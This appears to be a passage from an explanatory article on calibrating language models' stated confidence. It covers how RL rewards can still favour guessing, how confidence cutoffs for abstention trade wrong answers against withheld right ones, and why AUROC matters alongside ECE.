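Before using RL to train a model on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one version on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. On unrelated tests, this version had a lower ECE than the version without fine-tuning (0.18 compared with 0.25), but its accuracy was 7 points lower. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned.

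### Acting on the percentage

This reward still encourages guessing. An "I don't know" can't match the reference answer, so it earns at most 0, while a guess with a 20% chance of being right, stated with 20% confidence, earns 0.04 on average. The model learns to state low confidence in such guesses, but it still gives them, and SimpleQA would count the wrong ones as errors.

Better calibrated confidence lowers the hallucination rate only if the model or its user acts on it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 40 of them correctly. It states 80% confidence in 40 answers, of which 32 are right, and 13% confidence in the other 60, of which 8 are right. These percentages are almost perfectly calibrated, but 60% of the answers are wrong. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it gives 32 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Errors fall to 8% of all questions and 20% of the answers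 given, but the model also withholds eight correct answers.

The cutoff works only because the model gives different confidences to different answers. If it had stated 40% for all 100, it would be just as well calibrated, but any cutoff would keep every answer or discard every one. AUROC therefore matters more than ECE to a developer who can choose a cutoff by testing the model on questions with known answers. An ordinary user who takes "90%" at face value needs about 90% of those answers to be correct.

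Confidence can also help a system choose among several answers. Damani and colleagues generated multiple answers to each question and weighted each vote by its stated confidence. This gave higher average accuracy across seven tests than a plain majority vote, though the winning answer can still be false if the system never abstains.

A model's stated confidence, even when well calibrated, applies only to its final answer. In the medical experiment by Jiang and colleagues, calibration improved while the claims in the reasoning became less accurate, so a user who relies on the explanation needs to check it separately.

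*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a position paper, argues for calibrated abstention and, like Kalai and colleagues, proposes changes to benchmarks. If a small model accurately stated its confidence when asked about rare facts, most of the percentages would be very low, and a sensible cutoff would remove most of its answers.
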